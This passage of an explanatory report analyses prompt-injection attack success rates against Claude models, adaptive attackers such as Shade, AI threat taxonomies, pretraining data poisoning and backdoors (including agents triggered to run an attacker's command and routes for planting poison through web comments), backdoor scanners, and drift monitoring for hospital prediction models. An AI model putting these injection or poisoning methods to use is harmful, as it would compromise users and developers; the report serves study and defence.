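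The gap arises because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose a test has two scenarios, one where each try succeeds 10% of the time and one where no try ever succeeds. The average success rate for a single try is 5%. After ten tries, the attacker has a 65% chance of having broken the first scenario and no chance of having broken the second. The average is 33%, instead of the 40% the formula gives for a 5% rate. By a hundred tries, the average has levelled off at 50%. In general, when success rates differ between scenarios, putting the average rate into the formula overestimates the attacker's success over repeated tries, because 1 − (1 − p)^k rises ever more slowly as p grows.

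Anthropic published newer figures for three of its models in September 2026. They come from a newer Gray Swan benchmark with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan chose because they had worked against several models. The formula columns below are calculated from the rounded rate for one try.

| Model | 1 try | 10 tries, measured | 10 tries, formula | 15 tries, measured | 15 tries, formula |
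|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 3.9% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 6.5% | 8.6% |

These rates are far below those for Opus 4.5, although the two benchmarks used different attacks. Among other companies' models, attacks succeeded after 15 tries in 9.2% of cases against the best model and in 24% to 53% against most. Fable 5.2 succeeded Fable 5.1 in November, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews its system card.

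A fixed set of known attacks is a lenient test, however, because real attackers adapt, and Anthropic warns that it can give a false sense of security. Gray Swan therefore also built Shade, an automated attacker that improves by trial and error. Shade trained on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then made 200 attempts at each scenario against the newer ones. Against Fable 5.1, 9.3% of its attempts succeeded, and it broke 31 of the 40 scenarios at least once. A stronger version, trained for longer, succeeded in 57% of attempts and broke 38 scenarios. Anthropic considers these conditions unrealistically harsh, since a real attacker cannot rehearse on the exact target. That objection is fair, but the same model still has an injection rate of 0.1% or 57% depending on who attacks it and where, so neither figure is enough on its own to describe its vulnerability.

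The Shade results also show that successes are unevenly spread. In tests on computer-use agents, Opus 5 faced 2,800 tries across 14 scenarios. Five succeeded, all in the same scenario. Five successes spread at random would have hit about four scenarios. VentureBeat reports that on a graphical interface, 17.8% of single tries succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, and that the figure reached 78.6% by the 200th try. The formula would give 86% after only ten tries. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 tries. Operators therefore learn more from testing their own application repeatedly than from any published average.

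### A safeguard that weakened another safeguard

Fable 5.1's poor coding results came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers some requests in its place. Anthropic runs a classifier, a separate model that sorts requests, to stop people from using Fable 5.1 for cyberattacks. Opus 4.8 answers the requests that the classifier flags, and the classifier often flags coding tasks. In the first Shade test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response, and about 10% of the attacks on it succeeded. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests in that test and 2,826 in the test with the stronger attacker, and no attack on it succeeded in either.

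The classifier diverted risky requests and the older model answered them, as designed, but the combination sent most of the coding work to a model that was easier to hijack. Neither of Microsoft's lists has a specific entry for this kind of failure, which comes from the interaction between parts. Anthropic noticed it because it recorded which model had answered each request. Without that record, engineers would naturally have concluded that Fable 5.1 was weak against injection, and might have spent months retraining the wrong model.

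Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. Meanwhile, another filter inspects tool results before the model acts on them, and it reduced the stronger attacker's success rate from 57% to 13%. For agents that use a web browser, Anthropic combines this filter with a second one that blocks dangerous actions. With both, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in ten tries in each of 110 test environments. Those attacks were developed against an older model, so an attacker who practised against the two filters might do better.

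### Why the companies' figures do not line up

Models cannot be ranked by their resistance to injection because developers measure different things. OpenAI published a robustness score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5, where higher is better, while Anthropic reported that 31.5% of attack attempts succeeded against a browser agent without safeguards. VentureBeat explains that the two figures are not comparable because OpenAI tested known attacks in one setting, while Anthropic used an adaptive attacker across 129 environments.

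Known attacks are also becoming less useful as tests. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, scoring so well that the results no longer distinguish them. OpenAI has responded by training a model, GPT-Red, to find new attacks. Like Shade, it is an attacker that improves along with the defence. This improves the tests but makes results harder to compare over time, because a higher attack success rate may only mean that the attacker has improved.

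### Three other lists

Microsoft's list is one of several with different purposes. The terminology by Vassilev and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology gives researchers and regulators common names for attacks. It classifies attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, knowledge and access, and links them to published defences. It covers attacks on models, including attacks on training data, in much more detail than Microsoft's list, but it treats agents only briefly and does not cover accidents.

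ATLAS, from the US non-profit MITRE, is for people who defend systems. It grew out of a catalogue that MITRE, Microsoft and 11 other organisations produced in 2020. It lists the techniques that attackers use at each stage of an attack, from reconnaissance to the final damage, with examples from real incidents and demonstrations. A security team can use it to describe an incident or rehearse one. It is of little help when an agent misreads an instruction and deletes the wrong table, because no attacker is involved.

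The third list comes from OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its short rankings of software risks. It published ten risks for agents on 9 December 2025, and NeuralTrust, a security company, mentions cascading failures and rogue agents among them. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* lists goal hijacking, supply chain weaknesses, unexpected execution of code, poisoning of memory and context, insecure communication between agents, and exploitation of people's trust in agents. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* adds the other two, misuse of tools and abuse of identities and privileges. A developer can check ten items before every release, but the list omits most of the harms in Microsoft's safety row, such as bias and emotional dependence on an agent.

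OWASP's list included goal hijacking, supply chain compromise and context contamination six months before Microsoft's revision, and its entries on identity and on communication between agents cover much of trust escalation. Visual attacks and disclosure have no entry of their own among OWASP's ten. A company that had compared several lists in December 2025 would already have known about most of the seven categories Microsoft later added.

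Microsoft's list barely covers gradual change. None of the 27 original entries or the seven additions describes a model whose behaviour shifts after its provider updates it, or one that grows less accurate as the world changes. The closest it comes is advice to keep outside tools at fixed versions and watch for changes in them, which guards against tampering and would also reveal a non-malicious update. The gap exists because Microsoft left out failures that agents inherit from their models. That decision also excludes most poisoning of training data, because the attacker does the damage before anyone has built an agent.

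## Poisoned training data and the number of documents it takes

Pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, uses text mostly from the public web. Anyone can publish a web page, so an outsider may be able to add poisoned documents to the training data. Researchers used to express the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs as a percentage of the whole, often 0.1%.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the amount of poisoned data an attack needs is best measured as a percentage of the training data. They worked at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models), the Alan Turing Institute (the UK's national institute for data science and AI) and two universities.

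### The experiment

The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model normally received about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, following a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the smallest trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

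The backdoor was harmless and was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase but behave normally otherwise. Gibberish is also convenient because researchers can measure it during pretraining, whereas they can reliably test for behaviour such as writing insecure code only after further training.

The measure was perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(tᵢ))

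N is the number of tokens and p(tᵢ) is the probability of token i given the text before it. A perplexity of 20 means each token is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. The researchers had each model continue 300 pieces of text with and without the trigger. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point where the text was noticeably worse.

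The larger models were no harder to poison than the smaller ones. The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents and succeeded at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. The results for 250 documents are less uniform than the paper's title suggests. Curves published by Anthropic show a final rise of about 240 for the smallest model and roughly 400 to 500 for the others. With 500 documents, the final rise was between about 355 and 460 for all four sizes.

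A second backdoor made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues planted it in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. Again, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. The same held for fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. It took 50 to 90 poisoned examples to make OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo switch language more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset contained 1,000 examples or 100,000.

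### Why the count changes a threat list

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. For the largest model the share was

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

For the smallest it was 0.0035%, about 22 times as much.

If the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs is fixed, training on more data offers no protection. A larger dataset also gives the attacker more places to plant a document. If the attacker instead needed 0.1% of the data, that would take about 7,000 documents of this length for the smallest model, 155,000 for the largest, and 6 million for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens. A team that assumed a fixed percentage would lower the occurrence score for poisoning with each larger model, and might drop the entry altogether.

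A list of failure modes drawn up beforehand would have included poisoned training data, because the terminology by Vassilev and colleagues already covered it. The list could still have led people to give poisoning too low a priority, because an attacker who controls a fixed percentage of the web sounds far-fetched.

Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. Another plausible reason is that clean text rarely contains the trigger, so adding more of it does not contradict what the model learns from the poisoned documents.

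Poison that lowers a model's general quality works differently. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models predicted clean text as the poisoned share ε increased. The relative rise in perplexity, Δ, approximately followed

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where C and a vary with the model's size and the length of training. Here the share does matter, so a threat list needs one entry for backdoors and another for general damage.

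Applying the fixed count of poisoned documents to today's largest models is still an extrapolation, because they have far more weights than the largest model tested, which had 13 billion. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody knows how far the pattern continues.

### Harder behaviours

One objection is that gibberish is easy to teach. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a much more dangerous backdoor, which makes an agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into agents using only clean data.

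With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the backdoor worked on 92.7% of test prompts in the largest model when the trigger was ordinary text that could occur in a user's own request, and on 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string. In both cases, a prompt counted as a success if at least one of 32 tries worked, so the 92.7% rate is compatible with an average success rate of about 8% per try.

The researchers also tried 2,500 documents with the rare string, or 0.0005% of the data, and success fell to 1.4% in a single training run. Souly and colleagues got a far stronger result with 250 documents, although the total amount of poisoned text was similar because their documents were longer. The objection is therefore partly right, and a threat list should not give 250 as the number needed for every backdoor.

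Larger models were again more vulnerable. With the ordinary trigger, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. All three models trained on the same amount of text, so the number and share of poisoned documents were the same for each, and the experiment cannot show which of the two matters for this behaviour.

### Why ordinary evaluations miss a backdoor

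A backdoor is an extreme case of the rare failure that random test questions miss. If one ordinary prompt in a billion contains the trigger, an evaluation with 10,000 such prompts will miss it 99.999% of the time. Even if a test prompt did contain the trigger, the failure would be easy to overlook, because one garbled answer in 10,000 lowers the score by 0.01 percentage points.

Guessing is also hopeless if the trigger is long enough. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^25 five-token phrases. A computer that tried a million phrases a second for a year would test about one in 300 billion of them.

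Benchmark scores fit this argument. Souly and colleagues compared a poisoned Pythia model with a clean one on eight standard benchmarks, and no score differed by more than one percentage point. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, and the clean model averaged 58.3%.

In *ToxScreen*, however, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models and found that some scored very differently on tests of truthfulness. Models also became easier to jailbreak, meaning that more prompts could get them to ignore their safety training. Unexplained results like these are worth investigating even if nobody has found a trigger.

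In all these experiments the researchers knew about the backdoor because they had planted it. In a deployed model, a victim might be the first person to notice the backdoor, and the attacker chooses when to use the trigger.

### Provenance and filtering

Anthropic argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting chosen text into a dataset at all, more than the number of documents needed. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how hard this is for text placed in public comments on web pages. They replaced comments in stored copies of pages, without posting anything on real sites, and ran the copies through the software that prepares training data.

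| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives when software extracts the page's text | 71.9% |
| The page survives filtering for form, language and quality | 5.5% |
| All three | 0.13% |

At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automation. But they count every page with comments as open to the attacker, so moderators and spam filters should make the attack harder in practice. They also found that advertisements are a poor route, because their content does not appear in the extracted text.

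The filters removed most pages, whether or not they were poisoned. Pages with their original comments survived only slightly more often than poisoned pages, at 7.2%. Developers designed these filters to remove badly written or useless text, so they can miss false text that is well written. A filter must also be very effective if an attack needs only a fixed number of poisoned documents, because one that catches 90% of 2,500 such documents still leaves 250.

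Some developers use a model to rewrite web text before training on it. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed gibberish poison but kept about two-thirds of the false claims. Rewriting would probably have stopped the attack that Souly and colleagues studied, but probably not an attack written in natural prose.

Recording the provenance of each document, meaning where it came from, lets developers favour trusted sources and find out which models were trained on a source that later proves bad. It does not reveal which documents are poisoned. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the origin of pretraining data as part of an agent's security. This is sensible, but they did not measure how much it would reduce the risk.

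Anthropic describes poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the documents first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model. This order helps the defender little unless they have a reliable way to inspect them.

### Further training on clean data

Chatbots go through several stages of training after pretraining, so later safety training might remove a backdoor, and Souly and colleagues found some support for this. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor in the poisoned Pythia model. Fine-tuning the model on 2,000 examples meant to imitate safety training then reduced the attack's success rate almost to zero. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples brought the success rate below 30%.

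These examples were unrealistically well targeted, because they taught the models to answer German questions in English, almost the exact opposite of the planted behaviour. A developer who does not know about a backdoor cannot target it so precisely.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, also deactivated a backdoor from an earlier stage. In Hu and colleagues' largest model, by contrast, the backdoor with the ordinary trigger persisted, working on 92.0% of prompts after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) summarises earlier work in which three of four planted behaviours outlasted this kind of training. The fourth, compliance with harmful requests, did not persist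 as strongly.

Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over a competitor that needed no trigger. Fine-tuning on clean data left about 40% of the effect in a model with 65 million weights, but less than 15% in one with 709 million. Larger models thus lost more of this bias, whereas Hu and colleagues found stronger backdoors in larger models.

Clean training may remove mainly the behaviours that it contradicts, which would explain most of these results. Safety training opposes compliance with harmful requests, and general chat training may well affect opinions about companies, but neither necessarily includes the trigger for a malicious command. This explanation is untested, but it gives developers a reason not to rely on ordinary safety training to remove unknown backdoors.

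Specialised methods may do better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites tests in which targeted latent adversarial training improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger. This method trains a model to behave well while researchers disturb its internal calculations.

### Scanning finished models

A company that downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights are public, usually cannot inspect the training data. Microsoft researchers developed a scanner for this situation, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe in detail. It works in four steps:

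1. Prompt the model with only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, using 510 different settings for generating text. Backdoored models often respond with pieces of their poisoned training data.
2. Find the fragments that recur in these outputs.
3. Place each fragment before ordinary prompts and score the model's reaction. A trigger tends to make the output more predictable and unlike the normal answer, and the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
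4. Take the ten best candidates and check whether any of them substantially changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner often needs only part of the trigger. In one small model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with up to 14 billion weights. It detected 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, and five of six that made a model write insecure code. In the missed cases, the trigger either did not appear among the recurring fragments or did not make the final ten. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, even a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would raise none about a quarter of the time.

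A more serious limitation is that the researchers considered only backdoors from fine-tuning. The first step of Microsoft's scanner depends on memorisation, and a model may memorise poisoned examples less well if they make up only 0.00016% of its pretraining data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) illustrates the problem with a backdoor that responds to obsessive interest in a fictional series rather than to a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 freely generated texts had anything to do with it. That test used a single generation setting, so it is not a full trial of the scanner.

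Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one of several defences. The scanner needs the model's files, so a customer who can access a model only through an endpoint cannot use it.

Other attempts to recover triggers have had mixed results, even when researchers knew which behaviour to look for. Hughes and colleagues found that three automated search methods never recovered the planted trigger and instead produced general jailbreaks. Testing candidates one by one worked wherever the backdoor was effective, but the researchers had included the real trigger among about 24,000 candidates. A defender could test every individual token this way, but not every phrase. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers based on meaning, such as the current year, and succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

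Defenders can also try to detect when a backdoor activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that simple classifiers reading a model's internal activity did this almost perfectly in controlled tests, without knowing the trigger. For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend checking commands before they run, since even a well-hidden backdoor has to issue the harmful command eventually. The limits on agents' tools that help against prompt injection would also help here. Neither measure would catch a poisoned chatbot that only gives biased advice, because it never issues a command.

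## Hospital prediction models when patients and practice change

A hospital prediction model uses a patient's records to estimate their risk of an outcome such as death or infection. Its predictions can get worse even without an attacker or a faulty update, because patients and medical practice change. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists causes including new patient groups, new equipment, new diseases and changes in how staff treat patients or collect data.

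Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied such changes in the records of 143,049 patients on the general internal medicine wards of seven Toronto hospitals. Their model, a neural network that processes a series of measurements in order, estimated every 24 hours the probability that a patient would die in hospital within the next two weeks. Its 91 inputs included laboratory tests, blood transfusions, imaging reports and administrative data. The researchers trained it on records from 2010 to 2018 and tested it on records from 2019 and 2020.

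The researchers simulated this model's deployment on old records, so they could compare alarms with what later happened to the patients. Because no doctor used the model, the simulation can't show how quickly hospital staff would have responded.

The main measure of quality was the AUROC, the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who dies than to a randomly chosen patient who survives. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The model scored 0.86 for patients with circulatory diseases but only 0.75 for a group made up mostly of palliative care patients.

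### Measuring a change in the inputs

The population stability index (PSI) is a simple measure of data drift. It divides an input into bands and compares the actual share of patients in each band, a, with the expected share from the training data, e:

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

Suppose a hospital's patients get older:

| Age band | Expected share (e) | Actual share (a) | (a − e) × ln(a / e) |
|---|---|---|---|
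| Under 50 | 30% | 20% | 0.041 |
| 50 to 74 | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| 75 and over | 30% | 40% | 0.029 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.07 |

Al-Horani and Tadesse propose investigating when the PSI exceeds 0.1 and retraining when it exceeds 0.2. Under these limits the hospital would do nothing, although its share of patients aged 75 and over has risen by a third. That may be the right decision, because each patient's age is an input to the model and its predictions can account for it.

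Fixed limits do not account for the number of patients. With ten bands and only 100 recent patients, the PSI averages about 0.09 even if nothing has changed, and it exceeds 0.1 about a third of the time. A small ward that followed these limits would often investigate random variation. The PSI is also calculated for one input at a time. If high blood pressure became rarer among old patients and more common among young ones, the index for age and the index for blood pressure could both stay at 0.

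A two-sample test can compare many inputs together. It asks whether two groups of patients could plausibly have come from the same population. One such test uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). A function k gives each pair of patients a similarity score, near 1 if they are almost identical and near 0 if they are very different. If x and x′ are patients from the old group, and y and y′ are from the new one, then

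MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

When nothing has changed, patients are as similar across the two groups as within them, and the result is close to 0. If the average similarity is 0.9 within each group but 0.6 between them, the result is 0.9 + 0.9 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.6. To test whether chance could explain a value, software typically pools the patients, splits them at random many times and recalculates MMD² for each split. If 1% of the random splits give a value at least as large, the p-value is 0.01. The same kind of test can compare a language model's answers from two dates.

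Subasri and colleagues first ran each patient's record through a classifier trained on the older data and kept only its output, a technique called black box shift estimation. They then used the MMD to compare these outputs, rather than the 91 inputs, between old and new patients. They chose this combination because it worked best on records they had altered by adding random noise or swapping inputs. To follow changes over time, they ran the test daily on patients from the previous 14 days, since the average stay was just under two weeks.

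Comparing outputs has the advantage of ignoring changes that don't affect the predictions, but it can miss changes that cancel out. If half the patients wrongly get higher risks and the other half wrongly get lower ones, the overall distribution of risks may look the same as before.

### The shifts in Toronto

Subasri and colleagues use "data shift" to mean any difference between the training data and later data, including a difference between two hospitals. They looked for shifts in situations where they expected problems.

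| Change | Did the detector find a shift? | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| From community hospitals to academic hospitals | Yes | AUROC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or over |
| From academic hospitals to community hospitals | No | The model transferred |
| A more sensitive version of the troponin test, which detects heart damage | No | None reported |
| Fewer BNP tests, which help diagnose heart failure | Yes | AUROC fell by 0.26 for nervous system diseases |
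| Fewer D-dimer tests, which help rule out blood clots | Yes | AUROC fell by 0.16 for digestive diseases and 0.11 for tumours |
| COVID-19 pandemic | Only in April 2020 | A model that never changed did worse than an updated one |

A fall of 0.26 is large enough to take a good model close to guessing. However, the researchers checked many diagnostic groups, some of them small. The paper's error estimates come from training the model five times with different starting weights, so they do not fully reflect how much a result could vary by chance in a small group. The direction of these effects is therefore more reliable than their exact size.

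The researchers found no shift when they treated the pandemic as one long period, but with a 14-day window they found one in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. A quarterly or yearly comparison can easily average away a shift that lasts a few weeks.

In Toronto, the upgraded troponin test was harmless, but it was damaging when doctors at one hospital ordered two other tests less often. One likely reason is that the researchers filled in missing results from neighbouring days, so fewer tests meant more filled-in values. A list of failure modes drawn up beforehand would probably have included "the laboratory changes a test", a standard example of data drift. A drop in orders is much less obvious because no instrument changes. "Doctors order a test less often" would be a useful addition to such a list, and a hospital can watch for it just by counting orders.

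The model did not exist when these shifts occurred, so nobody could have used it to notice them. The researchers analysed the data in 2022, two years after the last records and up to seven years after the first shift at the hospital that ordered fewer tests.

### Concept drift and late labels

Concept drift can leave every input statistic unchanged. For example, a hypothetical model assesses 1,000 patients a month. It gives 100 patients a 60% risk of death and predicts that they will die. The other 900 get a 3% risk, so it predicts that they will survive. Then a new treatment halves the number of deaths in the first group.

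| | Before the treatment | After the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at 60% and 3% predicted risk | 100 and 900 | 100 and 900 |
| Deaths in the high-risk group | 60 | 30 |
| Deaths in the low-risk group | 27 | 27 |
| Correct predictions | 933 (93.3%) | 903 (90.3%) |

Of the patients the model predicts will die, 70% now survive, up from 40%. The same kinds of patient still arrive, so the PSI is 0 for every input and the MMD shows no change. Comparing the model's outputs does not help either, because a model with fixed weights gives the same outputs for the same inputs. The detector in Toronto would miss this kind of change too, as would any method that uses only the model's inputs and outputs.

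*Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the realistic example of a model trained on data from before vaccination to predict COVID-19 deaths, which would dangerously overestimate the risk once most people were vaccinated. The article groups this with data shifts, but it is concept drift if vaccination status is not among the model's inputs, because a patient with the same recorded inputs now has a better chance of survival.

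The outcomes, or labels, that would reveal concept drift arrive late. A prediction of death within two weeks takes up to two weeks to check, plus the time for records to become available, and a prediction of five-year survival takes up to five years. For medical images, someone may have to examine each one and record the correct answer.

Rare outcomes add to the delay. Suppose a model normally identifies 80% of the patients who die, and this falls to 70%. A hospital needs data on about 140 deaths to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall with a conventional significance test. A ward with ten deaths a month would need about 14 months to collect them. This is a good reason to monitor inputs as well.

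Labels can also be misleading when doctors act on a model's warnings. If a model correctly warns that a patient is in danger and doctors save the patient, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records. A useful model can therefore seem to get worse, and retraining it on those records may lead it to classify similar patients as safe. Al-Horani and Tadesse list this kind of feedback among the failure modes of clinical AI. A hospital can reduce the problem by recording what staff did after each warning, but it can't know what would have happened without the warning.

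### Alarms for changes that do no harm

Statistical significance measures how unlikely a difference is to arise by chance, so a test with enough patients can flag a change too small to do much harm. Suppose the share of men among a hospital's patients rises from 50% to 51%. With 1,000 patients in each group, a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.65. With 50,000 in each, the p-value is about 0.002, which would trigger an alarm at the threshold of 0.01 that worked best in Toronto. The change would hardly affect a mortality model in either case.

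Frequent testing also causes false alarms. A daily test with a significance threshold of 0.01 will raise an alarm on three or four days a year even if nothing has changed. Real but ordinary variation causes more of them. An informatics specialist interviewed for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025) said that the team's predictions always drift, partly because of the seasons and the days of the week.

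A trial in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) shows how much depends on the choice of limits. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested a platform that monitored two commercial AI products without using correct diagnoses. They used old chest X-rays at two NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, the company behind the platform.

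The first check looked for unusual images. Software converted each X-ray into a list of numbers, x, and calculated Hotelling's T²:

T² = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)

Here m is the average list, and S describes how the numbers normally vary together, so T² is large for an image with an unusual combination of features. The researchers report a small proportion of unusual images, mostly with quality problems that staff could correct. But they set the limit slightly above the 90th percentile of the scores for these same images, so it would flag a little under 10% of them whatever their quality. Checking the flagged images can help staff find bad ones, but the number flagged is not evidence of drift.

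The second check tracked how often each product reported a finding, such as a collapsed lung. It used a cumulative sum (CUSUM), a running total that adds up small deviations until they become convincing. For each patient, the researchers first estimated the expected probability p of a positive output from age and sex. To test whether the odds of a positive output have doubled, the total changes by

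- ln(2 / (1 + p)) after a positive output
- ln(1 / (1 + p)) after a negative output

and it starts again from 0 whenever it would become negative. If p is 0.1, a positive output adds 0.60 and a negative one subtracts about 0.10. With the expected one positive in ten, the total tends to fall back to 0. If positives become much more common, it climbs until it crosses a limit and raises an alarm. A CUSUM can therefore detect a lasting change that is too small to notice on any single day.

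Luis and colleagues used 5,000 simulations to set each limit so that the chance of a false alarm was about 5%. A product with ten findings needs 20 charts, because each finding has one chart for too many positives and one for too few. If the charts were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Most findings remained stable in the trial, which is reassuring about false alarms, but the researchers had no correct diagnoses to check whether the charts had missed anything.

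The third check measured how often human readers accepted the product's output. Acceptance stayed level at one trust and rose over three months at the other, although neither product changed. The researchers suspect automation bias, people's tendency to rely on a machine too readily. Agreement between doctors and AI can rise because the doctors have stopped checking, so it can mislead when used as a quick substitute for labels.

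The platform kept its raw data for only 30 days. The researchers tried to extract the data at the second trust too late, so they could report the first two checks for only one trust. A hospital that discovered a problem after six months would also lack the records to investigate it.

It makes sense to treat drift alarms as a reason to investigate, and to weigh each one by how much the change behind it is likely to affect predictions. But even an important change can be hard to recognise. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* warns that a model may end up being used mainly for a subgroup on which it performs poorly, and that hospitals often do not record the characteristics that define the subgroup.

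### How often models degrade

The best-known figure on ageing models comes from Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*. They combined four standard types of model with 32 datasets and found degradation in 91% of the 128 pairs. For each pair they ran 20,000 simulations. Each one trained a model on a year of data up to a random date t₀ and tested it dT days later. They measured the relative error

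E(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

where MSE is the average squared error. A value of 1 means the model is as good as when it was new, and 2 means its squared error has doubled.

Only four of the datasets behind the 91% figure come from a hospital, and they concern how long patients wait for an examination, not their health. Fifteen others concern flight delays, eleven concern share prices, and two concern the weather in Basel. The figure is therefore not the share of medical AI models that degrade. The paper also gives no rule for how much worse a model must get to count as degraded. Share prices may have inflated the figure, because two of the four model types combine decision trees and generally cannot predict prices far above those in their training data. But the figure may understate degradation in hospitals, because Vela and colleagues excluded data with abrupt changes, which are common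 there.

The comparison of models on the same data is more useful than the headline figure. On one weather dataset, a simple linear model stayed accurate for years, while a neural network began to fail after about a year. Both models received the same data, so data drift alone cannot explain the difference. A hospital could run this kind of ageing test on its own records before choosing a model.

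### Recalibration, retraining, restriction and withdrawal

Recalibration is the least drastic repair. It leaves the model alone and corrects its probabilities with two numbers, α and β:

ln(p_new / (1 − p_new)) = α + β × ln(p_old / (1 − p_old))

In the new treatment example, α = −1.12 and β = 0.68 turn the outdated 60% risk into 30% and leave the 3% risk unchanged. β also serves as a warning, because it should be 1 for a well-calibrated model. Al-Horani and Tadesse would review a model when β differs from 1 by more than 20%, and here it differs by 32%. Recalibration needs relatively few patients because it estimates only two numbers. However, it keeps patients in the same order of risk, so it can't correct the ranking if the model now places the wrong patients highest.

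In Toronto, updating the model after a drift alarm worked better than updating it at fixed intervals. The best settings were updates every 120 days using data from the previous 60 days. Longer training made the model forget older patterns and fit the recent data too closely. Training on all recent patients also worked better than training only on those whose outcomes the model had predicted correctly.

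Subasri and colleagues report that these updates raised the AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic compared with a model that never changed. That figure is probably a misprint. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model could have scored at most 0.56, barely better than guessing, whereas the original model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the main diagnostic groups. The researchers also appear to have chosen the update settings using the same 18 months of data on which they report the result, which would make any gain look larger. Retraining probably helped, but the paper is not good evidence of how much.

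As the researchers fine-tuned a model on more and more data from community hospitals, it got steadily worse for academic hospitals. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (2025) also reviews test-time adaptation, which adjusts a model to new inputs as they arrive. This avoids waiting for labels, but without them it is hard to know whether an adjustment has helped.

A hospital can also restrict a model to the patients for whom it works. The Toronto model was weakest for people in palliative care, who may not need a warning that they could die soon, so a hospital could switch it off for them. Restriction is quick and needs no retraining, but someone has to check the results separately for each group, because a model can perform well on average and still perform poorly for some patients.

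Withdrawing the model is the right response if nobody understands the failure or if a wrong prediction could cause serious harm. Rolling back to an older version is not a substitute, because that version would be at least as out of date. Staff need a way to work without the model, and they may be out of practice if they have relied on it for years.

### Who decides

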